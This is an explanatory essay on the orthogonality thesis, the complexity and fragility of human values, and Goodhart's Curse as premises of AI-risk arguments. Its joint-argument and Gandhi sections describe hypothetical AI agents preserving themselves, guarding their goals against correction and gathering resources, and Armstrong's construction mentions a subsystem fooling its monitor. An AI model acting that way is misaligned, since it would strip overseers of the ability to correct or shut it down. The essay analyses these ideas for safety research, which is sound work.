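# The orthogonality thesis, the complexity of value and Goodhart's Curse as premises of AI safety arguments

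## What the three claims say and how they are combined

The orthogonality thesis, the complexity of value and Goodhart's Curse are three claims that many arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence take as premises. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The complexity of value is the claim that no short description captures what people care about. Goodhart's Curse is the claim that a powerful search with a slightly wrong target tends to settle on options where the target is wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave these ideas most of their current wording between 2009 and 2017. None of the three is itself a claim that AI is dangerous. The argument for danger combines them, usually with a fourth premise about the means that almost any goal-seeking system would have reason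 to want.

### Agents, goals and proxies

An agent is something that picks its actions for the sake of the outcomes it expects from them. A traveller choosing a hotel for a week's holiday is an agent, as is a chess program, and so would be a program that did the booking for her. Suppose the traveller wants a good week for its own sake. The good week is then her final goal, while saving money and renewing her passport are instrumental goals, because she pursues them only as means to it. If a rule gives every possible week a score, and her choices always amount to picking the option she expects to score highest, that rule is her utility function. It describes her choices from outside, so she need not have it in mind, though a programmer can also write a utility function directly into a machine.

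Intelligence has a narrow meaning in these debates. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) takes it to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the word in much the same way, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Neither definition includes good judgement about which ends are worth having. A traveller who can find any hotel on Earth in seconds is intelligent in this sense even if all she wants is to sleep behind as many green doors as possible.

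Our traveller cannot look up how good a week will be, so she sorts the hotels by their average guest rating. The rating is a proxy, a measurable target she uses in place of what she wants. Searching for a high score is optimisation, and optimisation pressure is how strongly the process selects for high scores. She applies much more pressure by comparing every listing in the world than by comparing six hotels in one village. For trained systems, researchers may instead measure pressure by how far training has moved a system from its starting behaviour.

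*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) formalises the same idea. Its optimiser takes a starting probability for each state of the world, a function that scores the states, and a number *k* for optimising power. At *k* = 0 the probabilities don't change. As *k* rises the expected score never falls, and as *k* grows without limit nearly all the probability gathers on states that score close to the maximum. One simple optimiser of this type multiplies each state's starting probability by *e* raised to the power of *k* times its score, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two hotels start out equally likely and have ratings of 4.8 and 4.9, this optimiser picks the higher-rated one about 52 per cent of the time at *k* = 1, about 73 per cent at *k* = 10, and more than 99.99 per cent at *k* = 100. A small gap in ratings therefore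 almost entirely determines a strong optimiser's choice, even if it reflects no real difference between the hotels.

### The claims one by one

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012 and stated it as the claim that a mind with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. On the weak form, a highly intelligent agent is possible for almost any goal that can be pursued at all. On the strong form, such an agent also need not be harder to build, less efficient or more defective than the goal itself requires. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. A more everyday example is a booking program that finds the quietest room in a city. Changing only the sign of its score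 would make it find the noisiest room, using the same maps and reviews.

Both forms are about which AI designs are possible, not which ones engineers will build. Yudkowsky says the thesis leaves open whether any researcher would want to make a paperclip maximiser, and Bostrom notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be possible without being easy to produce. The likelihood claim, that the AI systems people actually build are likely to end up with goals alien to ours, is a further claim that needs its own support, for instance from facts about how developers train their systems. Yudkowsky values the thesis as a premise for two conclusions. The hopeful one is that people could build a nice AI, and the other is that if they tried and failed, the AI would not become nice by itself.

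The complexity of value thesis concerns the content of human values rather than minds in general. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* says that if an AI could learn nothing more by watching or asking people once its makers had finished it, its utility function would have to contain a large amount of information for its actions to be even acceptably right. The usual measure of that information is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the thing in question. The claim rules out a short, self-contained recipe, but it allows an order such as "find out what people want and do that", which may be quite short because people would supply the missing information. Even a good holiday is hard to describe briefly: a traveller may want quiet without loneliness, new things but not every hour, and staff who are sincerely friendly.

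The fragility of value is a separate claim, which Yudkowsky made in 2009 in the essay *Value is Fragile*. As Cross and colleagues put it, if someone alters an accurate description of human values and optimises the world for the altered version, the result will not be valuable by the original. Complexity concerns how long the description has to be, while fragility concerns how much damage a mistake in it does. In MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), Yudkowsky compares this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect the caller to somebody 90 per cent similar to the person he wanted. A telephone number is short, so a description can be fragile without being complex. A description can also be complex without being fragile, as with an uncompressed digital photograph, which runs to millions of bits and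 looks much the same with a few hundred of them wrong. Usage is not quite settled, because Yudkowsky elsewhere treats fragility as one of three parts of the complexity thesis, alongside the claims that human values contain many independent facts and that no clever principle compresses them. Keeping complexity and fragility apart makes the later disputes easier to follow, since a person can accept that values are complex and deny that they are fragile.

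Goodhart's Curse is a claim about search, and Yudkowsky formed its name from Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1975, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. For example, hotel owners begin to buy reviews when bookings depend on ratings. The optimizer's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler described in 2006, is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be one whose value was overestimated, even when nobody cheats. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, explains it using holidays. The trip that looks best is more likely than the others to have been overestimated, so on average it is worse than expected.

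Together, the two imply that an agent strongly optimising a proxy, whether a person, a company or a program, will tend to find outcomes where the proxy greatly overstates true value, even though the agent isn't aiming for that difference. Yudkowsky's entry *Goodhart's Curse* writes *U* for the proxy and *V* for the true values, so the difference is *U* − *V*. It should grow with the number of options in the search, because a wider search will encounter more errors in the proxy.

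### The joint argument

In an early and very general version of the case for danger, Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that the outcome could be disastrous if a self-improving AI became too powerful for people to stop and if its goals differed from ours. The three claims bear on the second condition, as reasons to think that the goals would differ and that even a small difference would be harmful. Writers combine the claims in different ways, but a version that uses all three runs as follows.

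1. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals. A system can become extremely capable without coming to care about what people care about.
2. Good goals are hard to specify. What people care about takes a long description, so the goal that a system ends up with, through programming or through training, is likely to be a near miss at best.
3. Near misses grow under optimisation. A capable system that pursues a slightly wrong goal will bring about outcomes in which its goal and human values have come far apart, and those outcomes have little worth.
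4. The resulting system resists correction. Nearly any final goal gives an agent reason to keep running, to keep that goal and to gather resources, so people may not get to repair the mistake.

The conclusion is that a sufficiently powerful AI is likely to produce a future that has little value by human standards and that people cannot reverse, unless its makers have solved these problems first.

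Orthogonality supports only the first step. It rules out the idea that a smart enough machine would work out the right goals unaided, so its makers have to supply them. Complexity supports the second step by giving a reason to expect the makers to fall short. The second step is also where the claim about likelihood enters. Orthogonality leaves open what goals real systems will have, so moving from "could be alien" to "probably will be" requires another premise, either about how hard the right goals are to convey or about how training works.

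The third step relies on both Goodhart's Curse and fragility. Goodhart's Curse is a reason to think that the search will land where the description is wrong, and fragility is a reason to think that such places are very bad rather than slightly disappointing. Strength of optimisation matters to both. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Goodhart's law as an effect that amplifies misspecification, so a proxy may show no sign of failing under weak optimisation but break down under strong optimisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the same course over time, in which optimising the practical measure at first improves the thing people wanted, but past some point the link between them breaks and further optimisation makes things worse. If so, good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong system with the same goal would behave.

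The last step of the argument relies on a premise from outside the three claims, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. For example, a traveller going to the desert and one going to the beach both want money and a valid passport. Bostrom, who credits the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, lists five such means: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. An agent can do more for its goal if it continues to exist, so it has reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. An agent that wants paperclips can foresee that it would make fewer of them if its goal changed, so it has reason to prevent the change. But people would want to change the goal if they found that they had specified it slightly wrongly.

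Bostrom claims only that the means are useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Everitt and colleagues mention one exception, an agent that changes its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then deal with it. Designers might also aim for an exception by building an agent that cooperates when people try to fix it, a property called corrigibility.

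### The list of 2013

The "Five theses" post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is an early text that sets out several of these premises together. MIRI presented the theses as purely factual claims about AI from which its strategy followed. Three match premises above almost exactly: the orthogonality thesis, the convergent instrumental goals thesis and the complexity of value thesis. The post states the complexity thesis in a strong form, in which even idealised human preferences, the ones people would hold after reflecting as far as they could, have high Kolmogorov complexity. MIRI infers that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing we would find worthwhile. The near miss in the numbered argument is a different worry, and it falls under a separate thesis, the fragility of value. MIRI illustrates this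 thesis with an alien species that shares nearly all human values but has much less capacity for boredom, and so might spend most of its computing power replaying one perfect experience.

The remaining thesis, the intelligence explosion thesis, has no counterpart in the numbered steps. It is the claim that a sufficiently smart AI could quickly make itself much smarter by improving its own algorithms or by buying or stealing computer time. In the 2013 scheme, the extreme optimising power comes from this process.

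MIRI derives two "lemmas" from the five theses. The first, which Bostrom calls indirect normativity, is that a self-improving AI should work out what to do by studying human beings and idealising the way they decide, because giving it a collection of fine-sounding aims will produce a bad result. MIRI presents this as the answer to both complexity and fragility. The second is that orthogonality makes a friendly AI possible, but building one takes a large though limited amount of work beyond what any other kind of AI needs, partly because its goals must survive a very long series of self-modifications. MIRI therefore recommends starting the basic research early and making sure that some careful project has an advantage over careless ones. The list of theses became a reference point inside the organisation, and MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), a later attempt to state the premises of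 its mission, refers readers back to it.

Goodhart's Curse is not on the list. The name came later; Worley dates Yudkowsky's article on it to 2017. The 2013 text does include an example of what the name now covers. MIRI warns that an AI given the final goal of making people happy will simply turn people's pleasure centres up to the maximum. MIRI used this example to illustrate why lists of good-sounding aims fail, and did not offer a separate thesis about why a powerful search would end up at that particular outcome.

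## The case that intelligence and goals are independent

### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

The case for orthogonality begins with a warning against the common habit of crediting machines with human motives. Bostrom observes that human minds form a small, tight cluster within the space of all possible minds. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the slapstick comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains are nearly identical in structure. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

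Bostrom's thesis is that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." The underlying picture is a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a logically possible agent.

Bostrom also words the thesis more cautiously, as the claim that nearly every goal can in principle go with nearly every degree of intelligence, which leaves room for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent also has a goal only if that goal guides its decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. An agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom considers these constraints weak, and the limits on memory and processing power hardly matter for the highly intelligent systems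 that worry people.

Stuart Armstrong, who was Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concedes a little more in *General purpose intelligence* (2013), writing that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. He also excludes goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that fills five planets' worth of material or takes twenty years to look up. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. These include counting sand and making paperclips, so the exclusions give little support to the hope that intelligence brings good goals with it.

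### Motivation and reason

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. On his view, a woman who believes that her donation would save a life will give only if she also wants to save lives, or wants something else that giving would bring her. If he was right, it is a mistake to object to the orthogonality thesis on the grounds that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to hold true beliefs about what is good and that these beliefs would move it to do good.

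Bostrom does not want his thesis to depend on Hume's theory of motivation, so he describes three ways it could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation that comes from its beliefs. An agent might also become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs of the motivating kind. Or it might be possible to build an intelligent system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, and to point that system at any goal. Bostrom offers these only as possibilities, so they don't establish the thesis, but they do give its critics more to prove. A critic has to show that beliefs can motivate, that high intelligence always brings the right motivating beliefs, and that those beliefs always override the agent's other desires.

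The argument also relies heavily on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He tests the definition on a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. The man would rather face agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day, although when Tuesday arrives he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit argued that this indifference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be brilliant at planning, for example at arranging for every painful operation to fall on a Tuesday. He would then count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense even if he lacked something that full rationality requires.

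Bostrom treats morality in the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, an agent could be an excellent planner and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Moral realists have replies to this, but redefining intelligence is not a promising one because, as Yudkowsky points out, a machine that can build Dyson spheres, structures that capture the energy of a whole star, is equally powerful whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

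The narrow definition allows for a superb planner with no grasp of morality, but it doesn't prove that anyone could build one. If planning at the highest level required the same faculties as moral understanding, the two would occur together in practice, however we defined the words. The thesis therefore also needs arguments about how minds work.

### The aliens who pay for paperclips

Yudkowsky's main argument is of this kind, and he uses it to defend the strong form of the thesis. Bostrom defends only the weak form, which says that intelligent agents with strange goals are logically possible. Discovering that such agents were always slow, fragile or hard to build would refute the strong form but not the weak one.

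Yudkowsky's argument begins with a thought experiment in which aliens come to Earth and credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that people make.

1. To collect the money, people would have to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and how to find a plan that produces a lot of them.
2. They would find neither question especially hard. They would also remember to grow food and do whatever else kept production going.
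3. The answers to both questions are the same whatever reason someone has for asking.
4. An agent could therefore do the same reasoning without being paid, and act on the answers because paperclips are what it wants.

The weak form follows if such an agent is possible. The strong form also requires the agent to be able to make paperclips at least as well as equally intelligent people paid by the aliens to do so.

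The offer of payment also shows which goals the thesis excludes. No reward would enable people to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, so no agent could be good at that either. Yudkowsky sums this up by saying that agents are as tractable as their goals, meaning that the only unavoidable difficulty is that of the goal itself. He says he would be wrong if a paperclip maximiser could avoid seeing that its goal was pointless only through a defect in its ability to reflect, and if that defect limited its intelligence. A superintelligence making paperclips for pay would not have the defect and could outperform it. Special difficulties in keeping a goal, or in passing it on to successors, would also count against his view.

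The fourth step is the weak one. People who make paperclips for money do so as a means to ordinary human final goals. Their success would show that planning for paperclips is easy for a mind with human goals, but not quite that the planning works equally well in a mind that wants only paperclips.

Critics have suggested two ways in which an agent's goals might affect its abilities. One is that a paperclip maximiser would lack curiosity and so would be a poor scientist. Yudkowsky's answer is that research into electromagnetism leads to more paperclips in the long run, and an agent as clever as the critic would notice this and do the research. The second is that agents that want resources for their own sake will always be better at getting them than agents that want resources only as a means, so competition would eliminate the latter.

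*Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, a companion to Yudkowsky's entry on the reference site Arbital, answers this second worry. Any ambitious plan is already a long chain of subgoals, none of which may interfere with the ones it serves. An agent lays rails to move titanium, moves titanium to build a space probe, and builds the probe to find more matter. It already has to keep these steps consistent, so adding "and turn the matter into paperclips" at the end should take little extra computation. According to the article, a kinder goal might need, say, 5 per cent more computation, because the agent might have to check that none of its own calculations were sentient. A competent agent with that goal would simply do the extra work. Agents that only hoarded resources might run on less, but they would be useless to it because they would never hand the resources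 back.

These replies are convincing for a system that plans by tracing consequences and checking them against a goal, but less so for one whose skills and motives are mixed together. In the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests that, at some fixed level of organisation, a system's behaviour may have to reflect something about its goals. In that case, more complicated goals would take at least slightly more work to pursue. He also suggests that systems whose only goal is to spread their own influence may have an advantage, because other systems must spend effort on stopping internal processes from doing the same.

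Christiano disagrees mostly about how confident to be in the thesis. Yudkowsky had given it a 99 per cent probability, which Christiano thought far too high, although he was willing to call a weaker version very likely, in which an agent with an arbitrary goal need be only half as efficient as its rivals. He also thought a small loss of efficiency wouldn't matter much. In his toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and their productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent handicap would still win about 48 per cent of the time.

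### The size of the space of minds

A much more general argument for orthogonality is based on the number of possible minds. If a full description of a mind takes a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what "the AI" will want, as though all AIs belonged to a single species.

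The size argument is weak on its own, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. It works equally well for the claim that some possible mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5. Such a mind may well exist, but it could be feeble or very complicated to specify. He says that, for someone who doubts orthogonality, the size of the space supports at best an "ultraweak" version of the thesis, which is weaker than even the weak form because that form requires the agent with the strange goal to be highly intelligent. In Arbital's *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a reader compares the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. The reader thinks there could be theorems showing that enough cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. Yudkowsky replied that the size argument was only the first of six, ordered from weakest to strongest.

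Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be provides a better argument. How many paperclips a factory will make is a question of fact, which an agent can answer without any opinion about what ought to happen. An agent that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will miscount its paperclips and plan badly as a result, but an agent that prefers paperclips to people need not make any factual mistake, so its odd preference need not make it less capable.

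The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply moral relativism. A paperclip maximiser that takes a person apart for raw materials never considered the value of human life, so it doesn't disagree with us about it, and its behaviour is no evidence that paperclips matter as much as people do. However, an efficient thinker has to choose which experiments to run, and facts alone don't tell it which other facts are worth finding out. The argument therefore also relies on instrumental convergence. If much the same research is useful for most goals, a paperclip maximiser has good reason to do it.

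### Gandhi and the murder pill

Yudkowsky argues that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser, if one could exist, would not decide that its goal was silly and replace it. He gives the example of Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows what the pill does and refuses it, because he expects that taking it would lead to murders. A paperclip maximiser would refuse to rewrite itself to care about living beings for the same reason. An agent judges a change of goal by the goal it has now, and nearly every change looks like a loss by that standard.

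An agent may sometimes have reason to change its final goals. Bostrom notes that it might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete part of its utility function if storing that part took more resources than it was ever likely to be worth. People sometimes knowingly accept a change of goals. Someone who doesn't care much for children may still decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

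Gandhi also knows exactly what the pill does. An agent that learns, or that redesigns itself in ways it can't fully predict, might lose its goal without choosing to. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's entry makes the related objection that self-modifying agents may try to keep their goals, but this doesn't show that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. The Gandhi argument removes one objection to the weak form, that an intelligent agent with a strange goal would persuade itself to abandon that goal. It gives much less support to the strong form, which also requires that keeping the goal through repeated self-improvement not be especially difficult.

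### Designs with a free choice of goal

Researchers can go beyond thought experiments for some idealised agents by defining them completely in mathematical terms. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward. The definition does not specify what the reward is for. Armstrong points out that a designer could link it to any goal whose achievement can be measured, without changing the rest of the agent. Agents of this type are therefore counterexamples to the claim that every possible mind must come to value all sentient life.

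AIXI, though, cannot run on any computer. A computable variant, AIXI-tl, exists in theory but would need an enormous amount of computing power. Yudkowsky notes that AIXI-tl is also limited to goals about its own sensory input. Designers could make it seek a reward signal, but they could not easily give it the goal that large diamonds exist in the world. He doesn't see this as a counterexample, because the thesis requires only that some design exists for each goal, not that every design can have every goal.

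The simplest of these agents also can't modify themselves, which leaves open the possibility that orthogonality fails for agents capable of self-reflection. Researchers have tried to close this gap with "tiling agents", which can build successors that share their goals. According to Yudkowsky's entry, the most advanced designs as of early 2017 could still be given any utility function, but their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. For example, a procedure that needs 2^(2^*n*) steps would take about four billion steps at *n* = 5 and a 309-digit number of steps at *n* = 10.

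These designs are good evidence for the weak form but almost none about efficiency. Yudkowsky tries to shift the burden of proof to people who think all AIs will end up valuing sentient life. He says they have to explain why researchers could shrink these designs to a practical size when the goal is to protect life, but not when it is to make paperclips. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects machines to become kinder as they become more intelligent. It is less of a challenge to Christiano, who regards the argument from agents with unlimited computing power as the only robust one and says it doesn't address efficiency. He also thinks human values are much more likely than paperclips to be a goal that efficient systems cannot have, so it could be bad news if orthogonality fails.

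### Armstrong's constructive argument

Armstrong tries in three stages to extend the argument from ideal agents to ones that people could build. He first imagines an agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources and some goal G, whose task is to design an ordinary-sized agent that will pursue G in the real world. If it can succeed, an efficient real-world agent with goal G is possible, even though the designer itself could not exist.

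Armstrong says that denying the thesis means claiming that there is some goal G that no efficient real-world system could have. This would imply that a highly motivated human society would fail to build such a system even with a million years and vast resources, and that no training or evolution could produce one. It would also imply that even a society determined to achieve G itself could not do so. Armstrong admits that these consequences all follow from the original denial and merely show how strong it is. They make the denial look extravagant but add no independent evidence against it. One motive he suggests for the society is a threat from a powerful being, but this example has the same gap as the paperclip argument, because the society would then be pursuing G only as a means to survival.

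The second stage concerns AI at about the human level. If a design has an explicit utility function, programmers can replace it with another. For other designs, Armstrong points to the range of human motives, which runs from those of religious saints to those of serial killers. He thinks that people who could build a human-level AI could give it any goal that a human has ever had, and could then use training to push it further. He also describes how a goal that part of a program pursues only as a means could become the goal of the whole program. Someone with a gun to his head will work hard at almost anything the gunman demands, and he is no less intelligent for it. A designer could put both roles into one program, in which a simple monitor measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the rest of the system if progress falls short. The program as a whole would then pursue G. This works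 only for goals that the monitor can measure, and the threatened part would benefit from fooling the monitor if it could.

Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable at the third stage, which concerns superhuman AI. Such a system would have to be produced by design, evolution or self-improvement, and that process might not be able to reach every goal. He says the thesis could fail through "incompleteness", meaning that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories, or through "convergence", meaning that all such systems would end up with one of a small set of goals. He finds convergence very unlikely because designers who foresaw it would do everything they could to prevent it, and all of them would have to fail. He also questions why accidents and mistakes in design should lead to a few particular goals when they could just as well lead to a wide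 range. He grants that his argument is weaker against incompleteness.

Armstrong's most interesting argument uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If someone could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask the oracle what would happen if it took various actions, and then choose the one that would best advance G. Armstrong concludes that the combined system would be a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who denies orthogonality must also deny that oracles are possible.

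This is a serious problem for anyone who denies the thesis, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions. But the combined system could check only the plans that the human-level AI thought to ask about. To be superhuman at making plans as well as checking them, it would need an oracle that could also suggest the best plan for any given goal. Such an oracle would already be a general planner that accepts any goal, which is close to what the argument is meant to establish.

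Armstrong claims to have made the thesis more likely for systems that people could build, but not to have proved it. For those systems he argues for a weaker conclusion, that high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals extremely little. He thinks this has nearly all the same practical implications as the full thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a similarly modest version of the thesis, that training an AI to be very good at finding means to ends doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power.

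### What the thesis is for

The thesis leaves open which goals real systems will have, but it doesn't make an intelligent machine's behaviour unpredictable. Bostrom notes that people might predict it from what competent designers intended, from a human mind, if the machine was copied from one, or from the means that are useful for almost any goal. The thesis does contradict any claim that all AIs must end up with the same final goal, including the claims that they will all come to value sentient life or that they will all pursue only their own survival.

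Yudkowsky's two practical conclusions were that people could build a nice AI and that a failed attempt would not correct itself. MIRI supports the first conclusion by arguing that, although nearly every goal gives an agent a reason to acquire matter, including the atoms in human bodies, the orthogonality thesis also allows for an agent whose final goals rule out taking people apart.

The arguments support the warning about failure better than they support the claim that a nice AI is possible. The warning needs only the weak form of the thesis and some reason to think that an agent would keep a bad goal once it had one. The Gandhi argument provides that reason. The claim about a nice AI depends on whether the thesis holds for the particular goal of being nice. Yudkowsky says that nice AIs are possible only to the extent that people could say how to be nice if someone paid them a billion dollars.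 The constructions that use AIXI or Armstrong's monitor work best when the goal is easy to measure. A programmer can write a rule for counting paperclips, but nobody has yet written one for scoring how well human lives are going.

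## The case that human values are complex and fragile

The complexity thesis would explain why no such rule exists for human lives. If the thesis is right, any adequate rule would be long, however cleverly someone wrote it.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest program that produces it. It is very low for a string that repeats "01" half a million times, because one line of code can print the string. A record of a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. The first million digits of pi seem to have no pattern, but a short program can calculate them. The choice of programming language matters little for long strings, because a translator of fixed length lets a program in one language run in another. There is no general method for finding the shortest program, so anyone who says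 that something is complex in this sense has to argue from failed attempts to compress it or from where it came from.

Yudkowsky uses both kinds of argument, along with a point about counting. Most long strings have no short program because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Of all 1,000-byte strings, only about one in 2^80, or one in a million billion billion, could come from a program of 990 bytes or fewer. (Yudkowsky says fewer than one in 1,024, which is correct but a much weaker bound.) He concludes that we should expect attempts to reduce human values to one simple principle to fail, as he thinks Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce them to pleasure did.

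The counting argument is weaker than it looks because it applies to strings picked at random. Human values came from evolution, whose rules might be short, like the program for pi. Yudkowsky grants that a simple program might find human-like values by re-running entire evolutionary histories and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species. But it would need an absurd amount of computing power, and it might create and destroy vast numbers of beings that can suffer. He therefore claims only that no feasible and acceptable method would give us a short description of our values. This claim is more sensible than one about strict Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores how long a program takes to run, but it no longer comes with an exact measure.

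### Many goods and no core

The more direct evidence is the variety of things people want. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fairness, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. One objection is that people want most of these because they bring happiness. In response, Yudkowsky considers a powerful agent that wants only happiness. If all it could do was make people slightly freer, it might do that, because freedom tends to cheer people up. With more power, it would find better methods, such as making a huge number of brains and setting each to maximum happiness, and it would have no further use for freedom. Happiness and freedom go together in everyday life mostly because everyday options are limited.

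Yudkowsky also contrasts values with factual reasoning, which he thinks has a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. That core would help explain how humans, whose ancestors were selected for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, could discover general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that handles three kinds of moral problem well may still fail on a fourth.

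He explains the lack of a core in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Natural selection favours genes by a single standard, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, either directly or by helping its relatives. Selection spread genes for enjoying particular things, such as sex and sweet food, that led to more surviving offspring in the surroundings of the time. It did not produce humans who wanted only fitness, a concept no one had before the twentieth century. Each drive operates whether or not it still serves reproduction, which is why people enjoy sex with contraception.

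The chess computer Deep Blue scored positions using a rule with about 8,000 parts. They all served the aim of winning at chess, so a programmer who lost them could work out adequate replacements from that aim. Human values are different because we care about the parts themselves. Our drives arose because they helped people reproduce, but few people would agree to swap friendship for a more efficient way of having grandchildren.

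The evolutionary argument explains well why people have many drives, but not how many of them matter morally. The LessWrong wiki's older entry on the subject concedes that the morally relevant values might be a small and manageable subset. A comment in the forum discussion *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* adds that complex values fit well with moral anti-realism, on which value depends on facts about human beings, while simple values fit well with moral realism. The commenter cites a survey in which 56.3 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7 per cent towards anti-realism. This is a fair reason not to be overconfident that values are complex, but realism doesn't require simple values, because a realist can regard everything on Frankena's list as objectively good.

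Even a single value may need a long description. Yudkowsky imagines someone trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation with hallucinated friends. Each time the person rejects a suggestion, the correction gives the AI information it could not have worked out from the earlier ones. A strict hedonist might accept the wired brain, so her description would be shorter than most people's, but it would still have to distinguish a happy mind from a program that receives high rewards.

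### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A man in a wheelchair is outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is trapped inside. He owns an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. It can also favour higher-scoring outcomes by making them less likely to trigger a reset. The pump doesn't understand English, so he shows it a photograph of his mother and sets it to score outcomes by her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

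He could add a rule against explosions, but then she might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. He could add rules about her survival and her health, but she might still be traumatised, or end up alone on a desert island. Some outcomes involve trade-offs. It would be acceptable for the family dog to die fetching a fireman, though better if it didn't. The right judgement is much less clear if a convicted murderer dies saving her, or if she has a terminal illness and only eighteen months to live. Each patch records one judgement about one route to the goal, and there are far too many routes to list. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He grants that the full description is finite, since a human brain is finite, but says that this doesn't make it small.

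The story also relies on the pump being very powerful, because a short wish is dangerous mainly when something searches hard for ways to satisfy it. Suppose that without the pump, firefighters have a one in ten chance of rescuing the mother, and an explosion has a one in a million chance of throwing her out. A pump that required only that she end up outside would leave those odds at 100,000 to one, so the firefighters would almost always rescue her. The explosion would become the likelier result only if the scoring rule favoured it by a factor of more than 100,000, which a rule that rewards distance steeply enough can do.

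The example also depends on the pump being unable to ask questions. A passing fireman would need only to hear "Get my mother out!", because he already shares most of the son's values and can find out the rest. The complexity thesis likewise covers only a finished AI that gets no further data from people. Yudkowsky infers that designers will have to build AIs that learn values. He warns that the examples they learn from may leave some part of the description untested and therefore ambiguous. Whether learning can get close enough is a separate dispute.

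In a note he added in 2024, Yudkowsky says that people have misread the story as a prediction that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. He calls that prediction obviously false. The story is about how much an AI's goal has to include. An AI could know that the son would be horrified by the explosion and still cause it, if his horror played no part in its goal.

### A future without boredom

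In *Value is Fragile*, his original statement of the fragility thesis, Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise those morals. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings enjoying pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thinks such a future would exist only if something that valued it brought it about.

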